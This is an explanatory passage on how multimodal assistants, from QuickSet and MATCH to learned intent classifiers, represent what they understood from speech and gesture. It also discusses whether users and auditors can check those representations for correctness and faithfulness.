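# How AI assistants represent what they understood from multimodal commands, and whether people can check it

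## What must an assistant work out from a command, and what does it mean to check it?

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts on requests made in ordinary language. Examples include a speaker that plays music, a phone that sends messages and a household robot that fetches things. Many assistants take in more than words. A microphone, a keyboard, an eye tracker and a camera pointed at the user's hands each provide a mode, or channel through which a command arrives. A multimodal command is one whose meaning depends on more than one mode. A common example is "Put that there", said while pointing. The words specify the action, and the pointing shows what to move and where. Engineers have built systems for such commands since about 1980.

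Before it acts, an assistant has to interpret sound and pictures to work out what the user wants, and its interpretation may be wrong. People can catch an error beforehand, or find out afterwards what happened, only if they can read that interpretation and the assistant actually based its action on it.

### One command from start to finish

An assistant might be a household robot with a microphone, a camera and an arm. Two cups stand on a kitchen counter, a white one close to the user's hand and a blue one farther away. The user points past the white cup at the blue one and says "put that on the coffee table".

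The robot first has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. The same sentence could come from a television, or the user could be speaking to her son. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on short recorded scenes. In 447 of these scenes, there was request-like speech but no request to the assistant. Eleven models reported a request in more than half of those 447 scenes. The models made this mistake most often when the speech came from media or bystanders, or was aimed at another person.

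The assistant must then work out the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example in which one misheard noun led to a wrong answer. A spoken question mentioned a "mountie", but the system heard "Amante" and lost the only clue that the question concerned Canada. It chose New York instead of the right answer, Toronto.

Pointing is harder to interpret than it looks. Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), whose *MIGU* system lets robots follow speech and pointing together, trace the error to several sources. The user judges the cup's position from the eye but points from the fingertip, and the camera then has to estimate the finger's direction. For the user's own judgement of direction, the paper uses a standard deviation of 0.044 radians, taken from research on human vision. At two metres that is about nine centimetres, roughly the distance between two cups standing side by side.

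Models that take in images and text make a cruder mistake, often choosing whatever is near a pointing hand or stands out visually instead of following the line of the finger. In the kitchen example, that would be the white cup. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* by asking a range of models questions about first-person images of a pointing hand. The best closed model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7%, compared with 95.9% for people and about 30% for guessing. Extra training on simulated pointing scenes raised one open model's score from 58% to 78%, so a shortage of examples seems to be part of the problem.

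The assistant must also work out whether the finger indicates an object or a place. *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023) lists a case in which the robot already holds a water jug and the user says "put it over here", so the finger marks a place. In *That and There* (2019), a robot arm pointed and people interpreted the gesture, including in trials where the arm pointed between two mugs. The grammar of the cup command helps because "that" goes with the finger and "on the coffee table" gives the destination. A robot that combined the gesture and the words badly could take the spot under the finger as the destination.

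Action, object and destination also constrain one another. "Put" means grasping, carrying and releasing the object, and the assistant has to match "coffee table" to one piece of furniture and then find a free spot on it. In one trial by Lu and colleagues, a user pointed to show a robot where to set down a cup. The pointing geometry alone assigned substantial probability to the floor and to places near a trash can. Adding a model's general knowledge of where cups go shifted the estimate to the table.

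The assistant must also work out what the user did not say. The cup should stay upright, and it should go somewhere on the table, but the user has not said where. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 interactive systems, that users may leave out such a detail for different reasons. The user may not care, so any sensible spot will do. She may have a particular spot in mind, so the robot has to ask or guess. Or she may have no preference yet and form one when she sees the options. A robot that treats the second case like the first may put the cup in the wrong place without showing any doubt.

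The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that models now struggle more with these later steps than with hearing the words. On their scenes with sound and video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.3% on transcription. It recovered 82.9% of the pieces of information supplied by the spoken request, but only 44.7% of those that depended on what was visible, audible in the background or said earlier.

### What stands between the command and the action

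An intermediate representation is anything the system produces, between the raw input and the action, to represent what the user wants. Its form can vary widely for the same command.

| Form | What it might look like for the cup command | What a reader would not find in it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | put that on the coffee table | Which cup |
| Label | `MOVE_OBJECT` | Which cup, and where to |
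| Filled-in form | action: place; object: blue_cup; destination: coffee_table | Anything the form has no field for |
| Program | `pick(blue_cup)`, then `place(blue_cup, coffee_table)` | Why this cup and not the other |
| Written plan | "The user is pointing at the blue cup. I will carry it to the coffee table and set it down upright." | Any guarantee that the arm follows the text |
| Internal activations | Thousands of numbers for each step of a model's computation | Names of any kind |

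A system may produce several representations of the same command in sequence. *The MIT Voice Name System* (Subirana and Levinson, 2022) describes a prototype that breaks "add bananas to shopping list" into its grammatical parts and records the last verb ("add") and the last object ("bananas") in a small form. The paper also proposes turning "add bananas" into a three-line program that updates the list. The quantity would default to one because the user gave none. This default doesn't appear in the program, so a person who checked every line would still miss this decision by the system.

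In their hand-built design, people wrote the categories and the rules for combining them. The grammar accepts a handful of verbs for moving from one assistant to another, such as "switch" and "connect", and a reader can trace which rule matched. Any sentence outside the grammar fails. In a learned architecture, training fits the categories or the combination rules to data, such as thousands of images of people pointing at known objects. Such a system can handle wording that nobody foresaw, but it has no written rules for a reader to consult, and Lu and colleagues note that learned systems for pointing often do poorly on scenes unlike their training data.

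MIGU is a mixed architecture. Hand-written geometry computes how well the observed pointing direction *g* fits each point *x* on a candidate object *h*. A general-purpose vision-language model (one that takes in images and text) looks at the scene and the words and gives each candidate a confidence *c*. Combining the evidence from several modes into one interpretation is called fusion, and here it is a multiplication:

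*b(h)* ∝ *c(h)* × the largest value of *p(g | x)* over the points *x* on *h*

The system then scales the results so that they add up to one. In the kitchen, "that" fits both cups equally well, so the two confidences cancel and only the pointing finger affects the result. If the pointing fits the blue cup 1.3 times as well as the white one, the blue cup gets 0.57 and the white cup 0.43. If fetching the right cup is worth *R* and a question takes up *C* worth of the user's time and patience, acting at once is worth 0.57*R*, whereas asking "the blue one?" and then acting is worth *R* − *C*. The robot therefore asks when *C* is below 0.43*R*. In one real trial with bottles, the two leading candidates scored 0.54 and 0.41, and the robot asked.

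On 100 test scenes, MIGU found the right target 83% of the time, compared with 51% without the vision-language model and 46% without the geometry. The evidence that asking helps is weaker. In robot trials, asking raised success from 83.3% to 91.7%, but with eight tasks run three times each, that is 22 successes instead of 20. Lu and colleagues also warn that the model's confidences are only relative, so a user who saw "57%" should not expect the robot to be right 57% of the time.

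Voice systems also differ in whether they transcribe speech first. A cascade turns speech into text and passes only the text to a language model. A native audio model takes in the sound directly, although Billa found transcript-like text forming inside some of them. *C3* (2025) notes that the cascade loses features such as intonation during transcription. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that cascades typically do well on tasks about meaning and worse on tasks about the speaker or the tone of voice. For the cup command, the loss could matter in a small way, because a bare transcript leaves out the stress on "that" and the moment the user said it, and this timing links the word to the pointing finger.

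### Correct, faithful, checkable

A representation is correct if it matches what the user meant. Measuring this requires a reference to compare it with, and the choice of reference affects the result. In one scene from Chen and colleagues, a man says "Hey, agent, mute that sound" while his phone chimes. The model Seed 2.0 Lite transcribed his words perfectly and stated that he wanted to mute the notification sound from his mobile phone. It got two points out of three because it did not mention that a hand was holding the phone at the bottom edge of the picture. It is debatable whether the man, who wanted the sound to stop, would consider that omission a misunderstanding.

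A representation is faithful if changing it changes the action accordingly. Testing this requires intervening on the representation, not just inspecting it. Billa deleted the components of speech models' activations that predict text and checked whether the answers got worse, using random deletions as a comparison. Billa reports that the answers did depend on the text in the two models tested this way.

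A representation is checkable if a person can find a mistake in it with the time and information they have. This depends partly on the person, because a format that an engineer reads at a glance may mean nothing to the robot's owner.

None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the robot's screen reads "object: cup_2", cup_2 is the blue cup, and the arm fetches whichever object is listed in the form. The form is correct and faithful, but the user doesn't know which cup has which number, so she wouldn't have noticed the error if it had read "cup_1". Now suppose the screen outlines the blue cup in a camera image, which she can check instantly, but a separate network controls the arm and selects whichever cup has its handle turned towards the gripper. If that is currently the blue cup, the outline is correct and checkable but not faithful, because the arm would still reach for the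 blue cup if she tapped the white one to change the selection.

In the remaining case, the screen outlines the white cup and the arm is about to take it. The outline is faithful and checkable, but it marks the wrong cup. This failure is preferable to the others because, if the user is looking at the screen, she can see the mistake and her correction will change what the arm does.

### The act and its purpose

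A user's intent can be described at three levels, which Ram and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. A distal intent is for an end state, with the means left open. A proximal intent is for a concrete operation or setting. A motor intent is for a specific movement, as when someone demonstrates a motion for a machine to reproduce.

Suppose the user is about to sit down on the sofa. Her distal intent is to have her coffee within reach, the proximal intent is to move the blue cup to the coffee table, and the motor intent would be a particular grip and path for the arm. The form in the table above records the proximal intent correctly but has no field for the distal one. A robot that followed the form exactly could leave the cup on the far corner of the table, where she would have to get up to reach it.

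The boundaries between levels depend on the point of view. For the part of a robot that plans arm movements, "cup on table" is itself an end state, and it still has to find the grip and the path. So a claim that a representation is correct is of little use unless it specifies the level. Ram and colleagues count an instruction like "make it bigger" as explicit even though the system must look up what "it" refers to. By that rule the cup command is explicit too, but neither its words nor the gesture express the wish for coffee within reach. Closer attention to the command would not reveal that wish, so the robot would have to infer it or ask.

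### Who does the checking

An overseer is whoever checks the interpretation, and the job differs a good deal depending on who that is. The user knows which cup she meant and why, but she usually has only a second or two and sees only what the device shows her. A third party, such as an engineer looking into a complaint or an auditor sampling logs, may have hours and every file, but has only the records to go on. If the log reads "object: white_cup, destination: coffee_table, completed", it is internally consistent, and a third party can't tell from it that she wanted the other cup. Ram and colleagues similarly observe that when systems guess at unstated wishes, a wrong inference looks identical to a right one unless someone asks the user.

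Better records help an auditor check for some mistakes. People tested by Li and colleagues were nearly always right about a stranger's pointing, so an auditor with the camera image could probably tell which cup the user pointed to. A transcript is more likely to mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only transcripts, timings and the assistant's earlier replies, and it still covered 55.5% of the key information in the audio-visual scenes, close to the 63.4% covered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the sound and video. They suggest that GPT-5.4 filled some gaps using common sense and hints in the text. A human auditor can do the same, and may form a plausible account of the command without being able to tell which parts the records support.

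The purpose is even harder to recover because a camera can't record it. The records include it only if the system asked about it or wrote down a guess. Ram and colleagues found that the systems in their review, mostly tools for writing, coding and design, rarely turn intent into something a user can inspect and revise. Someone reading the log of the cup on the far corner would learn that something had gone wrong only from the user's complaint.

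## How did hand-built systems combine speech and gesture, and what did they record?

In 1980 Richard Bolt presented "Put-That-There", one of the first systems to combine speech with gesture. Users moved shapes around a large screen by talking and pointing. The system relied mainly on speech and used pointing only to work out what words like "that" and "there" referred to.

Johnston, Cohen and colleagues complained in *Unification-based Multimodal Integration* (1997) that most later systems still worked this way. Users could point but not draw, and the systems used a gesture only if a spoken phrase required one. Engineers also lacked a common notation for what a phrase and a gesture each contribute to a command, which made it hard to reuse one system's method in another.

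QuickSet ran on a three-pound handheld computer that displayed a map. Users spoke while drawing on the map with a pen to set up simulated training exercises for US Marine Corps platoon leaders. In the older speech-only interface to the same simulation, creating one line on the map could take a 24-word sentence, most of it coordinates read out digit by digit. With QuickSet, the user said "phase line green" and drew the line.

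Sharon Oviatt, one of the co-authors, had already compared how the same people did the same map tasks with speech alone and with speech and pen together. With both, they finished 10% faster and made 36% fewer task errors. Mistakes about location made up 48% of user errors, and the pen nearly eliminated them. The error figures cover people's mistakes in giving commands, so they don't show how often a system like QuickSet misread a correct command.

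### Merging two partial commands

When a QuickSet user touches the map with the pen and says "M1A1 platoon", a type of tank platoon, the system sends the pen strokes to a gesture recogniser that can identify 26 gestures. The recogniser returns several possible matches with probabilities, because people draw carelessly and some gestures look alike. It often confuses routes and areas, which have no characteristic shapes. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words. In the 1997 version, the speech recogniser returned only its most likely result, but *Unification-based Multimodal Parsing* (Johnston, 1998) describes a version in which both recognisers returned ranked lists.

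QuickSet then rewrites each guess as a typed feature structure, which is a form with named fields and a type for each value. The spoken phrase becomes:

```
create_unit
    object:    unit  { type: m1a1, echelon: platoon }
    location:  point { }
```

The empty braces mean that the phrase gives no location but needs one, and that the location has to be a point. The pen mark was short, so it could be a point or a small line. The gesture side therefore supplies two structures:

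```
command
    location:  point { x: 95305, y: 94365 }

command
    location:  line  { (95301, 94360), (95305, 94365), (95310, 94380) }
```

QuickSet combines speech and gesture by unification, an operation that merges two structures if they are compatible and otherwise fails. If only one structure has a value for a field, the merged structure takes that value. If both have one, the types and values must agree. The type `command` is general and covers every command in the system, so it fits with `create_unit`, and the merged structure keeps the more specific type. The location field decides the matter. The phrase needs a point, so the line reading fails and the point reading goes through:

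```
create_unit
    object:    unit  { type: m1a1, echelon: platoon }
    location:  point { x: 95305, y: 94365 }
```

The system tries every pairing of a speech guess with a gesture guess and multiplies the probabilities of the pairs that merge. If the speech guess has a probability of 0.9, the line reading 0.6 and the point reading 0.4, the gesture recogniser ranks the wrong reading first. But the line can't merge with the phrase, so only the point reading remains, with a combined score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A component called the bridge agent translates the merged structure into an instruction for the simulator, and a platoon appears on the map.

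QuickSet also has to match each phrase to the right gesture. Studies of people using both modes had found that speech typically follows a gesture within three to four seconds, and that a gesture very rarely follows the speech it belongs to. QuickSet therefore tries to merge a phrase and a gesture only if they overlap in time or the phrase starts shortly after the gesture ends. With a four-second window, a phrase that begins three seconds after the pen leaves the screen can still complete the command. If the user touches the map only after finishing speaking, QuickSet does not combine the two.

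The rule has a drawback, because some gestures are complete commands on their own. Drawing the map symbol for a fortified line is enough to create one, but the user might still say "barbed wire" a second later and mean the ink only as the path of the wire. QuickSet therefore waits, and if a compatible phrase arrives within the time window, it chooses the combined reading, even when the recogniser gave the stand-alone reading a higher probability. Johnston and colleagues chose this preference to avoid acting on accidental commands, and they planned to soften it so that the system could choose the stand-alone reading when it was much more probable.

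### When one mode corrects the other

In the platoon example, speech corrected a gesture error. If the user had said "barbed wire", the system would have interpreted the same pen mark as a line, and "anti tank minefield" would have required an area.

Gesture can correct speech too, though more crudely. Because the microphone is always open, the recogniser sometimes turns background noise into a command. If it outputs "M1A1 platoon" when nobody has touched the map, the structure has no location and nothing to merge with, so QuickSet ignores it.

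Johnston and colleagues observed such corrections only informally and didn't report how often they happened. They tested QuickSet with the Marines and the US Army, so the observations come from more than a laboratory demonstration, but we can't tell from them how many errors went uncorrected.

The types can also make an error worse. Suppose the user draws a short line and says "barbed wire", but the speech recogniser returns only "M1A1 platoon". Unification rules out the line reading of the gesture, which was correct and may have been the most probable, and combines the point reading with the speech to create a platoon. The resulting form is complete and consistent, but wrong about both the object and the location. If the recogniser returned a ranked list of guesses that included "barbed wire", the pairing of "barbed wire" with the line could score higher than the platoon at a point.

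According to Johnston and colleagues, most gestures had several readings, but users rarely noticed because unification removed the wrong ones. This made the system pleasant to use, but it also hid how close a decision had been. If the system had chosen "platoon" by a small margin, the user had no reason to check it more carefully.

### Commands with several gestures

QuickSet's first design could merge only one phrase with one gesture, so it could not handle "put that there" with two pointing gestures, the command that gave Bolt's system its name. Johnston lists other commands that people had used in experiments but the design could not handle, such as "calculate distance from here to here". The rules for combining speech and gesture were also part of the program code, so nobody could read or change them separately.

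His solution was a multimodal grammar, a set of rules for how phrases and gestures combine. The old rule, which merges a phrase needing a location with a gesture supplying one, became one of many. Each rule specifies what the two parts must contain, how their timing must relate and how to calculate the probability of the combination. If "helicopter" has a probability of 0.85 and a tap on the map has 0.69, the basic rule gives the combination 0.59.

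To apply the rules, Johnston adapted chart parsing, a standard method for analysing sentences. A chart parser keeps a table of the pieces it has recognised so far and joins neighbouring pieces into larger ones. In a written sentence, a piece's neighbours are the words next to it. Speech and gestures can happen at the same time, and gestures spread over space as well, so there is no single order in which to arrange them. Johnston's parser labels each piece with the set of inputs it uses, whatever their order:

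*chart(X)* = every result of combining a piece from *chart(Y)* with a piece from *chart(Z)*, where *Y* ∪ *Z* = *X*, *Y* ∩ *Z* = ∅ and neither *Y* nor *Z* is empty

The second condition means that the two pieces being combined may not share any input. A user might say "sandbag wall from here to here" and tap the map twice, which gives the phrase *s* and the taps *g*₁ and *g*₂. The phrase comes with a list of two missing points. Combining {*s*} with {*g*₁} produces {*s*, *g*₁}, a wall with one end fixed. Adding {*g*₂} produces {*s*, *g*₁, *g*₂}, a complete command to build a wall between two coordinates. The parser can't use *g*₁ for both ends of the wall, because {*s*, *g*₁} already contains it. The phrase also requires the first tap to overlap the speech or come up to four seconds before it, and the second tap to follow the first.

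If several complete commands remain, the system carries out the most probable one and deletes every other command that uses any of the same inputs. It then checks what is left.

An engineer who wonders why the wall runs from the first tap to the second can look up the entry for "sandbag wall". But QuickSet's gesture recogniser included a neural network, so "hand-built" describes how these systems combined speech and gesture, and only partly how they recognised them.

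### One grammar for words, gestures and meaning

Johnston's parser still analysed the speech first and brought in the gestures afterwards. He and Srinivas Bangalore later replaced the two stages with one. In their grammar, each basic entry has slots for a word, a gesture symbol and a piece of meaning, and any slot can be empty. A program compiles the grammar into finite-state transducers, which are networks of states that read one sequence of symbols and write another. They run fast and can take in many competing guesses at once.

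Bangalore and Johnston, in *Robust Understanding in Multimodal Interfaces* (2009), used this method in MATCH, a guide to restaurants and subways in New York and Washington. Suppose a user circles two restaurants on the screen and says "phone numbers for these two restaurants". The circle has at least three readings. It could mark out an area of the map, select the two restaurants inside it or be a handwritten letter O. Only the second fits "these two restaurants", and the result is:

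```
<cmd> <info>
    <type> phone </type>
    <obj> <rest> [r12,r15] </rest> </obj>
</info> </cmd>
```

`r12` and `r15` are the two restaurants' numbers in the database. If the user had asked for Chinese restaurants "in this neighborhood", the system would have chosen the first reading, and the form would have contained an area.

People also select things in different ways. To select three restaurants, one user draws a single circle, another draws three, and a third circles a pair and then the remaining one. Writing a rule for each possibility would make the grammar enormous. MATCH instead combines neighbouring selections of the same type before it applies the grammar, so all three users' gestures can fit the phrase "these three restaurants".

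Timing also became more flexible. MATCH detects when the pen touches the screen and when the user presses the button to speak. If the user speaks while the pen is idle, MATCH waits a second or less before treating the command as speech only. If the pen is already down, it waits up to 15 seconds for the gesture recogniser to finish. An earlier version that didn't detect these events had to wait up to two or three seconds each time.

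### What happened when people left the grammar

Bangalore and Johnston tested MATCH on 16 AT&T employees who had never used it. These users found restaurants and subway routes in six tasks and produced 833 inputs: 491 with speech alone, 218 with speech and pen, and 124 with the pen alone. The grammar did not cover 62% of what they said.

The researchers kept the tutorial vague on purpose so that people might overestimate what the system could do. Practised users would probably have stayed within the grammar more often. But a public city guide has to work for newcomers, and most of these newcomers' sentences fell outside the grammar.

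Improving speech recognition alone reduced how often the system got the complete meaning right. At first, the recogniser could produce only sentences that the grammar accepted. It got 41.6% of the words right, yet the system got the complete meaning right for 50.7% of inputs involving speech. The researchers then trained a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is, on what users had said. Word accuracy rose to 73.8%, but with the grammar still interpreting the words, the share of completely correct meanings fell to 41.5%. Bangalore and Johnston explain that the restricted recogniser had replaced unexpected sentences with similar ones that the grammar knew, sometimes without changing the meaning. The better recogniser transcribed more of what people said, including many sentences that the grammar couldn't interpret.

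They then compared ways of interpreting those sentences. The first column below shows results from the stricter test, which used commands from a task missing from the training data. The second column shows results from a random split, where the same request could appear in both the training and test data.

| Method | Meaning completely right, new task | Meaning completely right, random split |
|---|---|---|
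| Grammar alone | 38.9% | 41.5% |
| Classifiers trained on users' commands | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Learned translation into wording the grammar accepts | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| Hand-designed edits into wording the grammar accepts | 63.2% | 68.4% |

Instead of using the grammar, the classifiers learned from examples to pick the action and its details. They easily beat the grammar when the test resembled the training data but did worse than it on a new task, which is unsurprising given that they had only a few hundred examples to learn from.

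The best method kept the grammar and changed the user's words to fit it. It searched for the insertions and deletions with the lowest total penalty that would turn the recognised sentence into one the grammar accepted. Deleting "please" carried a small penalty, but deleting "Chinese" or "cheap" carried a large one, because those words filled fields in the form. The method also completed names, changing "metropolitan museum" to "metropolitan museum of art" if the database contained only one matching place.

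When a grammar can't interpret a sentence, it returns nothing, so the user knows that something went wrong. These edits turn many such failures into answers, some of which are wrong. Bangalore and Johnston's simplest edit method found a meaning for about 70% of inputs, and about 73% of those meanings were right. Out of 100 commands, that is roughly 51 right interpretations, 19 wrong ones in a valid form, and 30 failures. The researchers note that the closest wording is not always the closest in meaning.

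Gestures caused a similar but smaller problem. The researchers tested 174 multimodal commands that the grammar covered, using correct human transcripts of the speech so that any remaining errors came from the gestures. The system got the full meaning right for 55.4% of the commands. Allowing it to edit gestures, for example by changing an area into a point or dropping a stray mark, raised this to 68.9%. The article reports the gain as an absolute improvement of 22.5%, but the two percentages are 13.5 points apart. The edits could not add a gesture, because the system would have had to invent what the user was pointing at. If someone says "these three" and the record contains only two restaurants, the system has no principled way to choose the third.

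The scoring also depends on how the researchers defined a right answer. An annotator replayed each user's voice and pen strokes on the map, then adjusted the transcribed input and ran it through MATCH's own interpreter until it produced the intended meaning. This saved time and avoided typing errors, but it limited the reference answers to meanings that MATCH could express. If a user wanted a restaurant quiet enough for a conversation and the form had no field for noise, an answer could be scored as completely right without recording that wish.

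### EMMA, a common format for the evidence

The final form in MATCH listed two restaurants without showing how sure the system was or which evidence it had used. Other components sometimes need that information, and so does anyone investigating a mistake. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, created a format for it called EMMA (Extensible MultiModal Annotation). *EMMA* (Baggia, Burnett and colleagues, 2009), edited by Johnston, sets out the first version.

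EMMA does not determine what a command means. Each application defines its own fields, such as `destination`, and EMMA wraps them in information about where they came from. In one of the standard's examples, the user says "destination" and circles Boston on a map. Shortened, and with times in milliseconds from the start of the speech, the record looks like this:

```
<derivation>
  <interpretation id="voice1" mode="voice" confidence="0.6"
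        start="0" end="1042" signal="sg23.wav">
     destination                      (what the recogniser heard)
  </interpretation>
  <interpretation id="ink1" mode="ink" confidence="0.5"
        start="100" end="2500" signal="ink5.inkml">
     Boston                           (what the pen circled)
  </interpretation>
</derivation>

<interpretation id="multimodal1" mode="voice ink" confidence="0.3">
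  <derived-from resource="#voice1"/>
  <derived-from resource="#ink1"/>
  <destination>Boston</destination>   (the combined result)
</interpretation>
```

An application would use the last line that contains data. The rest shows that the field name came from the voice and the city from the pen, and that the user started drawing a tenth of a second after starting to speak. The combined confidence of 0.3 is the product of the other two confidence values. The `signal` entries point to the original sound and pen strokes, so an auditor who doubts the word "destination" can listen to the recording.

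In an example of a longer chain of derivation, the first stage holds the words "From Boston to Denver tomorrow", the second sorts them into fields, and the third replaces "tomorrow" with 15 March 2003. If a traveller gets a ticket for the wrong day, the chain shows whether the system made the error in recognising the word or in calculating the date.

EMMA also lets a system record doubt. If the system can't tell whether the user said "flights from Boston to Denver" or "flights from Austin to Denver", it lists both, with the better one first. In the standard's example, the confidences are 0.75 and 0.68. These add up to more than one, so they are not the probabilities that each reading is right. Different recognisers may also use different scales, so a handwriting score of 0.7 is not necessarily better than a speech score of 0.6.

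Lists can contain other lists, which helps to show whether the uncertainty is about what the user said or what the user meant. The outer list might hold the possible words, "Boston" and "Austin". Under each, an inner list might hold two interpretations, that the user is naming a city or that the user wants a flight there. If a developer puts all four combinations into one flat list, it becomes difficult or impossible to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

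EMMA requires a record to identify the mode, but times, confidences, rejected readings and links to the recordings are optional. One compliant product may therefore store enough for an investigator to replay the whole decision, while another stores only `<destination>Boston</destination>` and the word "voice".

Companies used the 2009 version of EMMA to connect speech recognisers and language-understanding programs to telephone voice platforms and web browsers, according to Speech Technology's *EMMA 2.0 Lets Applications Decide What to Tell You and How*. In *EMMA*, Dahl, Denney and Kharidi (2015) published a first draft of version 2.0, which added a place for human annotations, partial results that arrive while the user is still speaking, and a way to describe the system's replies. They planned to include a version in JSON, a lighter data format that many web programs use, in a later draft.

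Version 2.0 never became a standard. The W3C group responsible for it closed in February 2017, as W3C's *Multimodal Interaction Working Group* page records. A notice quoted on SuikaWiki, a Japanese wiki about web standards, shows that the group had published 2.0 as a note that month and did not intend to maintain it.

### Graphs for gestures and shared understanding

Computational linguists have a notation of their own, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts joined by numbered roles. For "put that on the coffee table", the concept *put* sits at the top, with links to whoever does the putting, the thing to move and the destination. Brutti, Donatelli, Lai and Pustejovsky (2022), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Gesture*, extended the notation to hand movements. In a simplified version of their scheme, pointing at a cup looks like this:

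```
(d / deixis-GA
    :ARG0 (s / signaler)
    :ARG1 (c / cup)
    :ARG2 (a / actor))
```

The first line identifies the gesture as pointing. The other lines give who makes it, what it picks out and whom it addresses. Linking "that" in the speech graph to the cup in the gesture graph resolves the reference. The scheme also covers gestures that QuickSet users could not make with a pen, such as showing an object's shape with their hands.

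Other research has looked beyond the single command. *Dialogue-AMR* (Bonial et al., 2020) adds what the speaker is doing with a sentence, such as giving an order or asking a question, for conversations between people and robots. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven et al., 2025) uses the speech, gestures, actions and gaze of people solving a task together to track common ground, meaning what the group has established so far. A phrase like "the other one" often depends on this shared knowledge, but a form for one command has no field for it.

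AMR for gesture began as a way for people to annotate recordings. In that use, the graph can serve as a reference for what somebody meant, and no action depends on it. Whether the graph is faithful starts to matter only when a machine acts on it.

### How these records do on the three tests

QuickSet's merged structure is faithful by construction because the bridge agent acts on it. Changing *x* from 95305 to 96305 moves the platoon, and changing `platoon` to another unit size creates a different unit. If the program follows the design, an engineer can see this from the design alone, without an experiment like Billa's.

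This holds only for the fields that a later component reads. If an EMMA record says `confidence="0.3"` and the application ignores confidence, changing the number to 0.9 has no effect. A logged copy of the record doesn't affect the action either, although it is good evidence if the system wrote it from the same data it acted on. The simulator must also fill in whatever the form leaves out, such as the direction the platoon faces.

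The records are less certain to be correct, and coverage is the main limit. Even the best version of MATCH got more than a third of meanings at least partly wrong on new tasks. A fixed form makes such errors look orderly, because it can rule out a platoon with a line for a location but not a platoon in the wrong place.

QuickSet's users saw the platoon appear on the map rather than the feature structure behind it, so they could easily notice a mistake, but only after the system had acted. That is acceptable in a simulation, where they can delete the unit, but less so when the command sends an ambulance.

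For a third party, named fields are much easier to work with than raw recordings, but they may not be enough. The coordinates 95305 and 94365 mean little without the map that the user saw. In MATCH, if someone says "this restaurant" without a usable gesture, the system defaults to the last restaurant mentioned and writes its number in the same place as it would for a restaurant the user pointed to. An auditor who sees `<rest>r123</rest>` therefore needs the earlier stages of the record to find out whether the user circled that restaurant or the system inferred it from the conversation.

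## What is left to inspect when the combination of modes is learned from data?

An engineer can look up the rule QuickSet used to join a phrase to a pen mark. Learned fusion replaces that rule with numbers, which training adjusts until the system's answers match those people gave for a set of examples. Much of the research concerns intent recognition, which *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes as inferring a user's underlying goal from text, speech or other interaction data. The output is usually one label from a fixed list.

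### From several modes to one label

An encoder is a network that turns raw input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A system might have one encoder for the words, one for the sound of the voice and one for the video, producing the vectors *t*, *a* and *v*.

In early fusion, the system joins the vectors end to end and gives them to a single classifier. In the simplest case, the classifier computes a score for every label and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

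*scores* = *W*[*t*; *a*; *v*] + *b*

*probability of label k* = exp(*score of k*) / sum of exp(*score*) over all labels

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. If the classifier has only this one layer, an engineer can still split each score into a part from the words, a part from the voice and a part from the video. Most modern classifiers have several layers, in which the modes affect one another, so the score no longer splits as neatly into these parts.

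Late fusion gives each mode its own classifier and combines their predictions. If someone says "great job", the word classifier might score praise at 0.8 and taunt at 0.2, while the voice classifier scores praise at 0.3 and taunt at 0.7. Averaging gives praise 0.55, so the system outputs "Praise". Anyone who has the separate predictions can see that the voice classifier favored "taunt". But late fusion handles some combinations badly. Warm words alone suggest praise and a flat voice alone suggests a plain statement, but together they might indicate a taunt.

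With attention, the system computes how relevant each part of one mode is to a part of another. For the word "that" in the cup command, it might give three video frames relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the system adds the frames' vectors in those proportions. The weights show which frames contributed most to the mixture, but later layers may not use the mixture.

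Recent systems combine these methods. The one that Raj, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modality Agreement- and Conflict-Aware Prototype Hypergraph Learning for Multimodal Intent Understanding* encodes words, voice and video, combines them in pairs and then combines all three. Along the way it compares the vectors with "prototypes", which are patterns it learned in training. It also subtracts the modes' vectors from one another to represent conflict, since a mismatch between words and voice may be the best sign of sarcasm. It then mixes agreement *A* and conflict *C*, one number at a time:

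*I* = (1 − *ω*) × *A* + *ω* × *C*

The system computes a new weight *ω* for each clip. If *A* is 0.8, *C* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.25, the result is 0.65. It is also 0.65 if *A* is 0.9, *C* is 0.4 and *ω* is 0.5, so nobody can recover these values from the result alone. Raj and colleagues call the learned representations interpretable, but the prototypes are vectors without names. To find out what one stands for, a person would have to look at the clips that activate it and guess.

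### What the label leaves out

One line in the datasets for this task is "Hannah, can you update the SIM card on the robot?" A label such as "Ask for help" would be correct, but it leaves out Hannah, the SIM card and the robot. Similarly, a robot that had only the label `MOVE_OBJECT` for the cup command couldn't carry it out. Another component would have to work out what the finger was pointing at, and the label wouldn't help people check that component.

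The label also doesn't show which mode determined the result or which alternatives the system rejected. A developer could save the probabilities of the other labels, much as EMMA lets a system list its second choice. Those probabilities would show that "Taunt" was almost as likely as "Praise", but not that the system almost chose the white cup instead of the blue one, because the two cups share a label.

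### How often the words are enough

*Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much modes other than text contribute on two widely used datasets. MIntRec has 2,224 short clips from the television comedy *Superstore* and 20 labels, such as "Thank", "Joke" and "Arrange". MIntRec2.0 has 30 labels, and the study used about 9,300 of its clips. Each clip has video, sound and a transcript, so "text" in these experiments means the spoken words, and "audio" is mainly meant to add the tone of voice.

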